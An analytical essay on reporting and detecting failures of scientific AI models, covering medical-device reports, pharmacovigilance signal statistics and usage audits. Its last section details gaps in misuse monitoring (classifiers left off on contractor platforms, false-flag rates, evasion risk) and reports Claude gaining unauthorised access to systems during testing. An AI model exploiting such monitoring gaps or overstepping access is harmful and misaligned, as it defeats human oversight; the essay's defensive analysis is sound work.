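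The categories were not much help either. Reporters classed 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths, but the details of both deaths gave no reason to blame the device. In a case classed as an injury, a heart analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. A device with few reports could still pose a serious risk. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, and in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

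Some failures can't appear in a report on one patient. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. That alone doesn't show a malfunction, since it should happen with one such patient in five. If the program gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but only someone who looks at all 100 results together will notice. The same is true of a chemistry model that gives each compound a probability of being toxic.

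### The instrument that identifies microbes

The device with the most reports is also the most like a specialised scientific model. It is an instrument made by the French company bioMérieux that identifies microbes a laboratory has grown from a patient's sample. It uses a laser to turn some of the microbes' molecules into charged particles, then measures the particles' masses. Software compares the resulting pattern with a library of known profiles to name the microbe.

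Most of the 319 reports describe a misidentification. Many of these errors seem to come from limits in the library, so they resemble the poor predictions a biological model makes for organisms unlike its training data. The evidence for these errors, though, comes from laboratories using the instrument on patients' samples.

Babic and colleagues could not tell how serious the errors were. Reporters had classed 316 of them as malfunctions and three as injuries, but the database contained almost nothing else about severity. Misidentifying a microbe can be life-threatening if it leads a doctor to choose an antibiotic that doesn't work, or harmless if the treatment for both microbes is the same or a second test catches the mistake in time. To grade an error, an investigator would have to know which microbe was present, how the laboratory found out, and what treatment the patient received in the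 meantime.

The database also doesn't record how many samples the instrument identified correctly. The 319 errors would be about one in 300 if it had processed 100,000 samples, but about one in 300,000 if it had processed 100 million. A developer that hosts its own scientific model has records of how many requests the model has processed.

### Surgical navigation and recalls

A rise in reports after a company adds AI to a product looks like strong evidence against the AI. Reuters described such a case in a February 2026 investigation, which Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In about three years on the market without AI, there were seven reports of it malfunctioning and one of an injury. After its maker added a machine-learning algorithm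 in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured, according to the reports. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, responds that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI with any injury. The reports can't settle the matter, partly because the figures don't include the number of operations in each period, and surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021. An investigator would also want to know whether each error came from the new algorithm or from an older part of the system.

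Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have had nothing to do with the AI, or the person filling in the form may not have known that the product used AI.

Recalls are another way to check whether reports provide a warning. Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The team searched the FDA's database and the European safety notices for each device, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43.

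Part of that gap may come from the search, which matched device and manufacturer names, and a company can also find a fault before any user complains. Even so, a hospital that relied on these two public sources would have had no warning of half the recalls. Reports were still associated with recalls, as manufacturers recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources but only 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. The most common type of problem reported for recalled devices was in how people used them, which a test of the algorithm alone would probably miss.

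### What a report on a scientific model should contain

The device forms are a guide to what to ask for. A report on a scientific model could be valid with as little information as a drug report needs: a reporter who can be contacted, a model, an output, and an account of what went wrong or nearly did. A developer would need more details to investigate the report. Balendran and colleagues list many of these for hospital systems, including the version, the other software involved and the sequence of events. The table adapts their list to laboratory work.

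| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model name, version and date of use | The developer may have changed the model since |
| Base model | The general model underneath, if there is one | Other specialised models may share the fault |
| Input | The exact question, sequence or structure, with the earlier conversation and settings | Lets the developer run the case again |
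| Output | The full answer, with any confidence score | Separates a wrong answer from a misreading |
| Tools used | Databases, plugins and laboratory software that the model called on | The fault may lie in one of them |
| How the error was noticed | Who noticed, when, and through what check | Suggests how many similar errors escaped notice |
| Experimental result | What happened at the bench, with controls and repeats, or a note that nobody ran the experiment | Separates a bad prediction from a bad experiment |
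| Consequence | The harm done, and the harm that was likely if nobody had stepped in | Allows someone to grade severity |

A model might tell a chemist that two reagents are safe to store together, and the next morning a technician might see the bottles on the same shelf and move them. Nobody is hurt and there is no experiment to describe, but the rest of the table still applies. "How the error was noticed" may be the most informative line in it, because it shows that only luck and an alert technician prevented a fire.

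For the microbe instrument, the last three lines would have given Babic and colleagues much of the information they lacked. The laboratory would have recorded that a genetic test identified a different species two days later, and that the patient was on the wrong antibiotic for those two days.

A form this long would discourage people from reporting, but software can fill in much of it. A button beside each answer could attach the version, input, output and list of tools, so the scientist would write only two or three sentences. The scientist also needs a way to reopen the report, because the experimental result may not be available until weeks later.

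Some reports will themselves be dangerous or confidential. If a model has explained how to make a nerve agent, an exact copy of the input and output would give readers the instructions and a way to get more. Balendran and colleagues suggest public sites such as GitHub, where programmers already report software bugs, for reports without sensitive data, and private databases for the rest. A scientific model would need both. For example, the public entry could state that version 2.1 no longer refused a request that earlier versions had refused, while only a few vetted investigators could see the exchange itself.

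### Why scientists may not report

Doctors have had national reporting systems for decades, and many still don't know how to use them. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier international review and reports its finding that under-reporting depended strongly on professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Training and a visible reporting button should therefore help scientists report AI failures too, but scientists also have reasons not to report that doctors usually don't have.

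Secrecy is one obstacle to reporting. A drug company won't want to send a developer the structure of an unpublished compound, and an academic group may fear that a rival will learn what it is working on. The company could report only the chemical class and withhold the structure until both sides have signed a confidentiality agreement. Until then, the developer can't rerun the case. It can test similar compounds, but if the model gets those right, nobody will know whether the report was mistaken or the compound was unusual.

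Scientists may also fear blame. A student who followed a model's advice and ruined a month's work, or started a fire, may look careless for trusting it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and in return they receive protection from civil liability and from the aviation regulator's penalties, including licence suspension. Gailmard and colleagues credit the system with a marked improvement in aviation's safety culture, and recommend similar protection for people who report AI failures promptly and honestly, except in cases of misconduct or wilful negligence. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes voluntary reports, offers no formal legal protection.

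Anonymity would reassure people further, but it makes follow-up impossible, and the makers of the glucose monitor struggled to follow up even with users they could contact. As a compromise, an independent body could receive the reports. It would know who the reporter was and could pass on the developer's questions, but would withhold the reporter's name from the developer and the reporter's employer. NASA has this role in aviation, where it collects the reports but doesn't punish pilots.

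Reports are hardest to collect when scientists don't realise there is anything to report. A chemist whose compound doesn't work will usually suspect the reagents, the technique or bad luck before the model. Protecting reporters from blame or shortening the reporting form won't help with this.

Pooling results might reveal failures that a single laboratory would miss. A weakness in one chemical class may show only after about 50 experiments, which five laboratories could reach with ten each. They wouldn't have to decide whether the model caused any one failure, or write a report about it. Every few months, each would send in a tally listing the model version, the chemical class, the number of suggestions tried and the number that failed. Babic and colleagues propose something similar for medical devices, with quarterly updates from manufacturers on performance and conditions of use. Tallies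 would also supply the total number of uses, which spontaneous reports lack, and they reveal less than individual reports because they contain no chemical structures. Competing companies might still refuse to take part, since a tally shows roughly what kind of compound a company is working on.

Evidence of deliberate misuse has to come from colleagues or suppliers who notice something odd, or from the usage records.

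### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

A developer with two separate ways of finding incidents can use the overlap between their results to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose that over six months an audit of usage records finds 40 incidents and users report 30, and that 12 incidents are in both sets. The audit therefore found 12 of the 30 that users reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, the 40 it found are 40% of the total, so the total is 100. In general, with a incidents from one source, b from the other and m in both:

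estimated total = a × b / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two sources together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 went unnoticed.

Even when everything goes well, the estimate is rough. With only 12 incidents in common, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 for the total. The estimate also depends on recognising when a report and an audit record describe the same incident. If three of the 12 matches are missed because of poor records, it rises from 100 to 133. Matching requires the version, the input and the time of use, which is another reason to collect them.

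The larger assumption is that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident users report is as likely as any other to turn up in the audit. This is often untrue in practice. Users complain about spectacular errors, which also stand out in the records, while users and auditors both miss slightly wrong predictions. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If the audit instead mostly finds misuse and users mostly report wrong answers, few incidents will be in both sets, and the estimate will be too high.

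The recalled medical devices provide a test of the method because their true total is known. Of the 43 devices that Ren and colleagues counted as recalled, 14 were in the FDA's database, 15 were in the European notices and 8 were in both. The formula gives 14 × 15 / 8, or about 26 recalled devices, which implies that the two sources missed about five, but they actually missed 22. If a scientific model's audits and user reports overlap in the same way, the example's estimate of 42 missed incidents would be a minimum.

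## Finding a pattern in the reports

Suppose a shared database holds twelve reports that one chemistry model misclassified a hazard, for instance by labelling a corrosive compound as harmless. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the number of unreported errors is unknown. Drug regulators have the same problem and partly address it with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether people report one kind of event with a product more often than expected from the rest of the database. If they do, the regulator has a signal, which is information that suggests a possible new link between the product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation.

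### The two-by-two table

The analyst sorts every report in the database by whether it concerns this model and whether it describes this kind of error. The numbers here are hypothetical.

| | Wrong hazard classification | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chemistry model | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 9,740 | 9,800 |
| Total | 72 | 9,928 | 10,000 |

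Wrong classifications make up 6% of the reports about this model, but only 0.61% of the reports about all the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is one share divided by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 200) ÷ (60 / 9,800) = 9.8

The calculation doesn't require the number of people who use the model, because it uses reports of other problems as a substitute. This makes the method very convenient but also causes most of its difficulties.

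Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the ratio using the UK's database of suspected drug reactions. They counted a result as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. The chemistry model easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared of about 80.

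Evans and colleagues tried these rules on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, and 13% probably came from the patient's illness. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions is reassuring, but staff had to review about six signals for each one that needed more work.

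The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds that a report describes a wrong classification are 12 to 188 for this model and 60 to 9,740 for the others:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (12 × 9,740) / (188 × 60) = 10.4

The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small share of the reports. Unlike the PRR, the odds ratio is the same whether one compares the rows of the table or its columns. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the PRR by columns, which would give 8.8 here.

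Kenneth Rothman and colleagues argued for the odds ratio in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004). They wanted analysts to apply the principles of a case-control study, in which researchers choose the comparison group deliberately. This choice can greatly change the ratios. If the chemistry model goes offline for a day and 1,800 users complain, its 12 wrong classifications become 12 out of 2,000 reports, and both ratios fall to about 1, although the model classifies no better than before. An analyst can restore the original figures by leaving the outage complaints out of the comparison.

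Chance makes any such ratio uncertain. Analysts usually calculate a 95% range for the odds ratio on a logarithmic scale:

ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For the chemistry model, this gives a range of 5.5 to 19.6. Most of the uncertainty comes from 1/a, the term for the twelve reports, so a larger database of reports on other models would barely narrow the range. A common rule, used in *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, is to accept a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the range is above 1. *Safety Profiles Related to Dosing Errors of Rapid-Acting Insulin Analogs* follows guidance from the European Medicines Agency and requires five reports.

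### Why one report should count for little

Another way to read the table is to ask how many wrong classifications one would expect if this model were like the rest. The model accounts for 200 of the 10,000 reports, so it should have the same share of the 72 wrong classifications:

expected count = (200 × 72) / 10,000 = 1.44

Twelve reports are 8.3 times the expected count. For a different model and a much rarer error, one report against an expected count of 0.05 gives a ratio of 20, but ratios this high will occur by chance if the database has many such pairs of model and error. With a thousand pairs, each with an expected count of 0.05, about 49 will have at least one report even if none of the models has an unusual fault. Each of those 49 will have a ratio of 20 or more, so an analyst who starts at the top of a list ranked by ratio could spend weeks investigating chance results.

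Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards an ordinary value, and pulls hardest when there is little evidence. The information component (IC) does it by adding 0.5 to both counts:

IC = log2[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

On this scale, 0 means the number of reports is as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. The chemistry model's score is log2(12.5 / 1.94), or about 2.7. For the single report, the ratio shrinks from 20 to 1.5 / 0.55, or about 2.7, which gives a score of about 1.4.

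The usual threshold is stricter and requires the lower end of the IC's 95% range to be above zero. R Documentation's *Information component* explains the calculation. The analyst starts with a gamma distribution (a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative) with a shape of observed + 0.5 and a rate of expected + 0.5, finds the point with 2.5% of the distribution below it, and takes the logarithm of that point.

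| | Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | IC | Lower bound of IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hazard classifications | 12 | 1.44 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| The rarer error | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.4 | −2.3 |

A lower bound of −2.3 means the true ratio could be as low as a fifth, so the single report is no evidence of an unusual fault. One or two reports cannot pass this test, however small the expected count. R Documentation gives the minimum as more than three reports, but by the formula three are enough if the expected count is below about a third.

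Shrinkage is meant for faults that look ordinary in any single report. If even one person reports that a model has explained how to make a nerve agent, somebody should still read that report the same day.

Andrew Bate and colleagues introduced the information component in 1998, in a more elaborate form. The simpler formula above comes from *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011).

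The 0.5 in that formula is a fixed choice. In 1999 William DuMouchel proposed estimating the right amount of shrinkage from the database itself, an approach called empirical Bayes. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the analyst fits two overlapping curves to the ratios for all pairs of drug and event. One curve typically covers the many pairs with ratios near 1, and the other covers the few with higher ratios. The analyst then adjusts each pair's ratio towards this overall pattern, a lot if the pair has few reports and hardly at all if it has many. The adjusted ratio is abbreviated EBGM, and a common threshold requires the lower end of its range to be above 2.

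Tan and colleagues use a simpler model, with only one curve, to show how much shrinkage can lower a ratio. One report against an expected count of 0.01 gives a raw ratio of 100, which the model shrinks to 2.94.

The study of mineralocorticoid drugs accepted a signal only if it passed all four tests (PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM). This removes many weak signals, but the tests aren't independent, because they all use the same reports. If the comparison group is badly chosen, all four will be wrong. Tan and colleagues prefer analysts to report the size of a ratio and its range rather than a plain yes or no. For example, two drugs might both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, but if the range is 1.05 to 4.95 for the first and 1.45 to 1.65 for the second, the second estimate is far more reliable.

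### Checking every week

A developer won't want to wait a year before testing the reports, but testing them every week makes a false alarm more likely. If each week's new reports are tested separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, over 20 weeks and 93% over a year. Testing the running total instead lowers these figures, because each total includes the one before, but the chance of a false alarm is still well above 5%.

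The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, faces this problem with new vaccines, because it checks health records for adverse events every week. It uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and Silva (2015) explain in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. The Poisson version, for counts of events, needs the number of events so far, c, and the number expected by now if nothing is wrong, μ. It compares two explanations of the count: that events are occurring at the normal rate, and that they are occurring at whatever higher rate fits best. When c is larger than μ, the strength of evidence for the higher rate is

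LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c / μ)

The investigators decide in advance how long to watch, measured in expected events. They then look up the critical value for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 5%. They raise an alarm the first time the LLR reaches that value.

Suppose the developer of the chemistry model expects one report of a wrong classification every two weeks, based on an earlier version, and plans to watch for 20 weeks. That is ten expected reports in all. If the developer also requires at least three reports before raising an alarm, the critical value in Kulldorff and Silva's tables is 3.06. After four weeks, the developer expects two reports but has seven:

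LLR = 2 − 7 + 7 × ln(7 / 2) = 3.77

That value triggers an alarm, but the 2.59 from six reports would not have. The next table shows the number of reports needed for an alarm at each of four points, compared with the number needed if the developer planned to test only once, at that point.

| Time | Expected reports | Reports needed in a single test | Reports needed when checking throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
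| Week 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Week 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Week 10 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Week 20 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

The price of being able to stop in any week is therefore one to three extra reports, which seems cheap. (It is slightly cheaper still in practice, because the critical values allow for a check after every report, not just once a week.)

Without the minimum of three, the test could raise an alarm on the first report if it came early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that a minimum can also speed up detection. For a product that doubles the risk, monitored until 20 events would normally have occurred, raising the minimum from one report to three increased the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and cut the average wait, measured in expected events, from 6.96 to 6.62. Detection improves because ruling out very early alarms lets investigators use a lower critical value later. Kulldorff and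 Silva suggest a minimum of three to six reports.

All of this depends on the expected number being right. Suppose a news story makes users of the chemistry model twice as likely to report a wrong classification, but the model itself hasn't changed. The count then looks the same as it would if the error rate had doubled. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, the developer in the example would have a 73% chance of a false alarm, which would come after about eight weeks on average.

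### Reports without a count of uses

These methods are routine for drugs, but a non-exhaustive search of the medical and computing literature found no study that applied the PRR, the ROR or the information component to AI incidents or AI medical devices.

The closest study is about self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these compulsory reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together. Allowing for delays in reporting raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

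The team then used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Anyone relying on the public database would have had almost no idea when collisions were becoming more common.

This is a bigger problem for tests of a trend, such as the sequential test, than for disproportionality analysis. If people become twice as likely to report every kind of problem with a model, its total number of reports doubles but its PRR stays the same. The PRR becomes misleading when reporting changes for one kind of problem and not the others, and Abraham and colleagues did not test for that.

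The number of incidents in the public database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles fell, although the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Similarly, a scientific model whose use is growing quickly could receive more complaints each month while making fewer errors per use.

Readers can misjudge a product's risk from reports of harm if they don't know how often people use it. In *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, Segar, Lambeth and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,930 reports to the FDA about four heart catheter systems that treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses. Fluid or blood collecting around the heart appeared in 13.2% of the reports, but it occurred in 0.36% of procedures in a registry of 17,642 patients treated with one of the systems. A reader who mistook the share of reports for the share of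 procedures would overstate the risk more than 30-fold.

Segar and colleagues also found that strokes and similar events made up 40.2% of the reports on one system, Varipulse, and 6.7% of those on the other three together, which gives a PRR of about 6. They didn't compare the systems statistically, partly because the database has no count of procedures. A ratio of 6 could mean that Varipulse causes more strokes, or that doctors report fewer of its other problems. Indeed, its share of malfunction reports was well below that of the two systems with the most reports. A signal of this size deserves investigation, but we can't tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

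A developer that hosts its own model can count how often it is used, but the count has to include only uses in which the reported error could have occurred. Suppose two chemistry models each receive a million requests and twelve reports of wrong hazard classifications in a month. If one classified hazards 400,000 times and the other 40,000 times, the second has ten times as many reports per classification, though both have the same number per request. Even the number of reports per classification may differ from the actual error rate.

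### Linked reports and publicity

The formulas treat each report as independent evidence. This assumption roughly holds for patients, since one person's rash doesn't cause another's. But a single software fault can affect every user at once and produce thousands of reports. News coverage can also produce many reports of the same incident. The 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had 565 reports, or about 7.5 each.

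Suppose all twelve wrong classifications came from one laboratory, where a faulty plugin had swapped two columns in a table of compounds. If the analyst counts them as one incident, there is one observed case against an expected 1.15, and the signal disappears. If twelve unconnected laboratories had each reported the error, all twelve reports should count separately.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. For finding signals, it is probably best to count all failures with the same cause at one laboratory as one incident. The database should record the number of wrong outputs separately, because it helps in judging how much harm the fault could do.

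Publicity is harder to correct for. Abraham and colleagues tried to do so for 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They measured public attention by Google searches for the word, and use by the number of programmers who had bookmarked the main deepfake tools on GitHub. The raw counts surged in 2023, but after the adjustment the change came in March 2022. Such corrections can move an apparent turning point by most of a year, but there is no compulsory record of deepfakes to show which date is right. Bookmarks are also a poor measure of how many people use a tool to deceive anyone.

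For a scientific model, a simpler precaution is to record when the error happened as well as when the user reported it. If most of the reports that arrive after a news story describe errors from months earlier, the story has probably prompted people to report old problems, and the model may be no worse than before.

### Versions and base models

Frequent updates divide the reports by model version into groups too small to test. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, and a hosted language model may change much more often.

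Suppose the 200 reports on the chemistry model are split evenly over four versions, each with 50 reports, three of them about wrong classifications. Each version's PRR is still 8.7, but its expected count is now 0.36, and the lower bound of its information component falls just below zero. Each version also falls short of the European guidance's minimum of five reports of the problem. Sorting the same reports by version therefore hides a signal that was very strong for the model as a whole.

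Pooling reports from all versions of a model recovers a signal that was lost when the reports were split by version. But if an update in the latest version caused the fault, thousands of reports on earlier versions will dilute the signal and can hide it. An analyst should therefore test each version separately and the whole family together.

The same applies to specialised models that share a base model. Two reports about each of six chemistry models may mean little until somebody notices that the developers all fine-tuned the same general model. Classes of drugs with similar structures are a close parallel in drug safety. Tan and colleagues describe a test that examines a whole class at once and controls the overall rate of false alarms. This control matters because each extra grouping is another chance to find a pattern that isn't there.

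### A fair comparison

The hypothetical table compares the chemistry model's reports with those for every other model in the database. Most of those models may never classify a hazard. A protein model can't mislabel a corrosive solvent if nobody asks it to classify one, so including its reports makes the chemistry model look worse than it is.

*Pancreatic Adverse Events Associated With Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs, warns that signals will be inaccurate if the only comparison is with all other drugs, and adds a comparison with other cancer treatments. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,800 reports about other AI models concern chemistry models, and that these include 55 of the 60 wrong classifications. Against those models alone, the PRR falls from 9.8 to 1.1, so wrong classifications make up about the same share of this model's reports as of its rivals'. The model could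 still be unsafe, because comparing chemistry models with each other can't reveal whether they all classify hazards badly.

Limiting the comparison to similar products also leaves fewer reports, and AI databases are small to begin with. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, which covered only 36 of the devices it examined (about 5%). Gopannagari, Achuta and colleagues (2026) had just 33 reports on two non-AI systems in *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*. They list stimulated reporting, in which publicity or a warning prompts people to report, as a limitation of their data. With only 33 reports, five prompted this way could change which problem looks most common.

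When the pool is small, one product can also dominate the baseline against which the others are compared. In Babic and colleagues' data on AI devices, the instrument that identifies microbes accounts for about a third of the reports. If all of those reports described misidentifications, a second instrument with the same fault would reach a PRR of 2 only if more than two-thirds of its own reports described them. The empirical Bayes method would also work poorly here, because it would estimate the ordinary ratio from a handful of products.

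Shared event codes, like the standard terms for drug reactions, would make patterns easier to find in the pooled reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI incidents have no standard classification. The AI Incident Database offers several classifications, but nobody has applied any of them to all its records.

Medical devices do have shared codes, and Ren and colleagues show that people can use them consistently. Two of the researchers coded safety notices independently, and their agreement was 0.80 out of a possible 1. The team then used a form of shrinkage to look for links between the codes and later recalls. Devices with reported problems in how people used them had an estimated 3.3 times the hazard of recall. But there were so few recalls that the uncertainty range was 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no link.

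The device codes would be too coarse for a scientific model. They include categories for temperature and for the strength of materials, but a wrong hazard classification, an invented reference and an unsafe protocol might all go under "output". A better set would give each of these failures its own code and group the codes under broader headings, so that an analyst with few reports could test the broader group.

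For most specialised models, the pool of reports will probably stay too small for disproportionality analysis for some time. The sequential test needs no reports about other models. A developer can use it if they have a reliable count of uses and a reporting rate from an earlier version, provided users are no more inclined to report than they were before.

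## Auditing how the model is used

A developer that hosts its own model can examine what people asked and what the model answered. This lets it find failures that nobody reported, including misuse by people who have reason to hide it. Staff couldn't read a million sessions, so a usage audit narrows them down. The developer logs the sessions, runs automated classifiers over them, groups the flagged ones by account or organisation, passes the most worrying to experts and acts on their conclusions.

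### GPT-Rosalind-5.5

In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an unusual set of safeguards, in which vetting and later monitoring provide much of the protection that other models get from refusals and filters. The model is also more capable in the laboratory than GPT-5.5, scoring 63.2% compared with 55.8% on a test of how changes to real protocols affect the results. OpenAI rates the model's biological and chemical capability as "High", one level below "Critical" in the company's framework for severe risks.

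Unlike GPT-5.5, the new model was trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. A great deal of dual-use research, which could be used for both good and harm, falls between ordinary biology and those requests, and the model will usually answer questions about it.

OpenAI also chose not to use automated monitors to block potentially unsafe answers in real time, although it does so for its widely available models. One argument for this choice is that a monitor that wrongly blocked 5% of answers would interrupt a biologist who asks 20 questions a day about once a day. But without real-time blocking, a harmful answer reaches the user before anyone can review it, so monitoring can only prevent later ones.

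OpenAI calls trusted access the primary safeguard. Before it approves an organisation, it reviews the applicant's mission, intended use, research governance and ability to control who uses the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Approved customers must limit the model to authorised users with a legitimate need, guard against misuse by insiders and remove people who no longer need access.

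This vets organisations more closely than individual users, because each customer chooses its own users. A respectable institute could still employ someone with bad intentions or lose a password. OpenAI would then have to notice the problem from how the account was used. It lists four kinds of signal for this: automated safety classifiers, account- or organisation-level indicators, information from customers and, "where available", specialist review. It looks for signs of weapons work, malicious cyber activity, unauthorised access and use that doesn't fit the approved purpose. It also tries to notice when a customer lets its access controls lapse or changes who uses the model.

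The system card leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the monitoring. OpenAI doesn't state how long it keeps logs, what share of real misuse its classifiers detect, how often they raise false alarms or how soon a specialist looks at a flag. It says review depends on how a customer has deployed the model and on what information OpenAI has, so OpenAI can probably see less of some customers' use than of others'.

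Publishing a detection rate might help someone evade the classifiers. Publishing a typical review time seems less harmful, and that figure matters a lot for a model without real-time blocking. A specialist who reads a flag within an hour might stop a project on its first day, but if the review takes a month, the user may already have finished.

### What goes into the log

Auditors can find only what the developer has logged. A useful log for a scientific model records much the same technical details as a good incident report, plus the user's account and organisation.

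In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers would never have heard of a dangerous request.

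Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and later had a language model check every message a person had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

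While the gap was open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 listed real-time classifiers, and manual vetting of users exempt from them, among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The company has since acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms in that report. A classifier can miss an entire route into the model even if it performs very well on the traffic it receives. A simple precaution would be to test every route weekly by sending a harmless request that should trigger the classifier and confirming that a flag arrives.

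Anthropic could review those eleven months only because it had kept the transcripts. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the customer's inputs and outputs. A classifier can in principle still check each message as it passes, and the provider might keep a count of the flags. But no expert can read a flagged session afterwards, and if the provider later discovers a kind of misuse it had not anticipated, it can't search for earlier examples.

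As a compromise, the provider could keep only flagged sessions, for a few weeks, or the customer could hold the log and hand over parts of it on request. Leaving the log with the customer works reasonably well for catching one dishonest employee but is useless if the customer itself is the concern.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose people use a biology model in a million sessions, of which 20 are of real concern. The classifier detects 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (All these numbers are hypothetical.)

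true flags = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false flags = 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one in 264 of the classifier's flags is correct, even though it sounds very accurate. At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 21 working weeks to read them all.

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% may well be too low for a specialised model. Most people who talk to a general assistant never mention a pathogen, which helps explain why the check of Anthropic's contractor traffic flagged so little. People who use a biology model to develop vaccines routinely ask about pathogens, and their questions can closely resemble those of someone planning harm. At a rate of 5%, there would be about 50,000 false flags, about one flag in 2,600 would be real, and the reviewer would need four years to check them all.

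Vetting users makes each flag even less likely to mark a real case. If trusted access keeps out nine-tenths of the people who would misuse the model, two sessions of concern remain instead of 20, among the same 50,000 false flags. The service is much safer, but its reviewers will hardly ever see a real case, and a reviewer who has read thousands of innocent sessions in a row may not look closely at the next one.

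Adding a slower, more careful classifier after the fast one leaves fewer flagged records to review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during testing. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

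In the biology example, a second classifier that kept 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones would cut the false flags from 50,000 to 1,000 and leave 17 true ones, so about one flag in 60 would be real. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If one language model wrongly flags a vaccine project, another may too.

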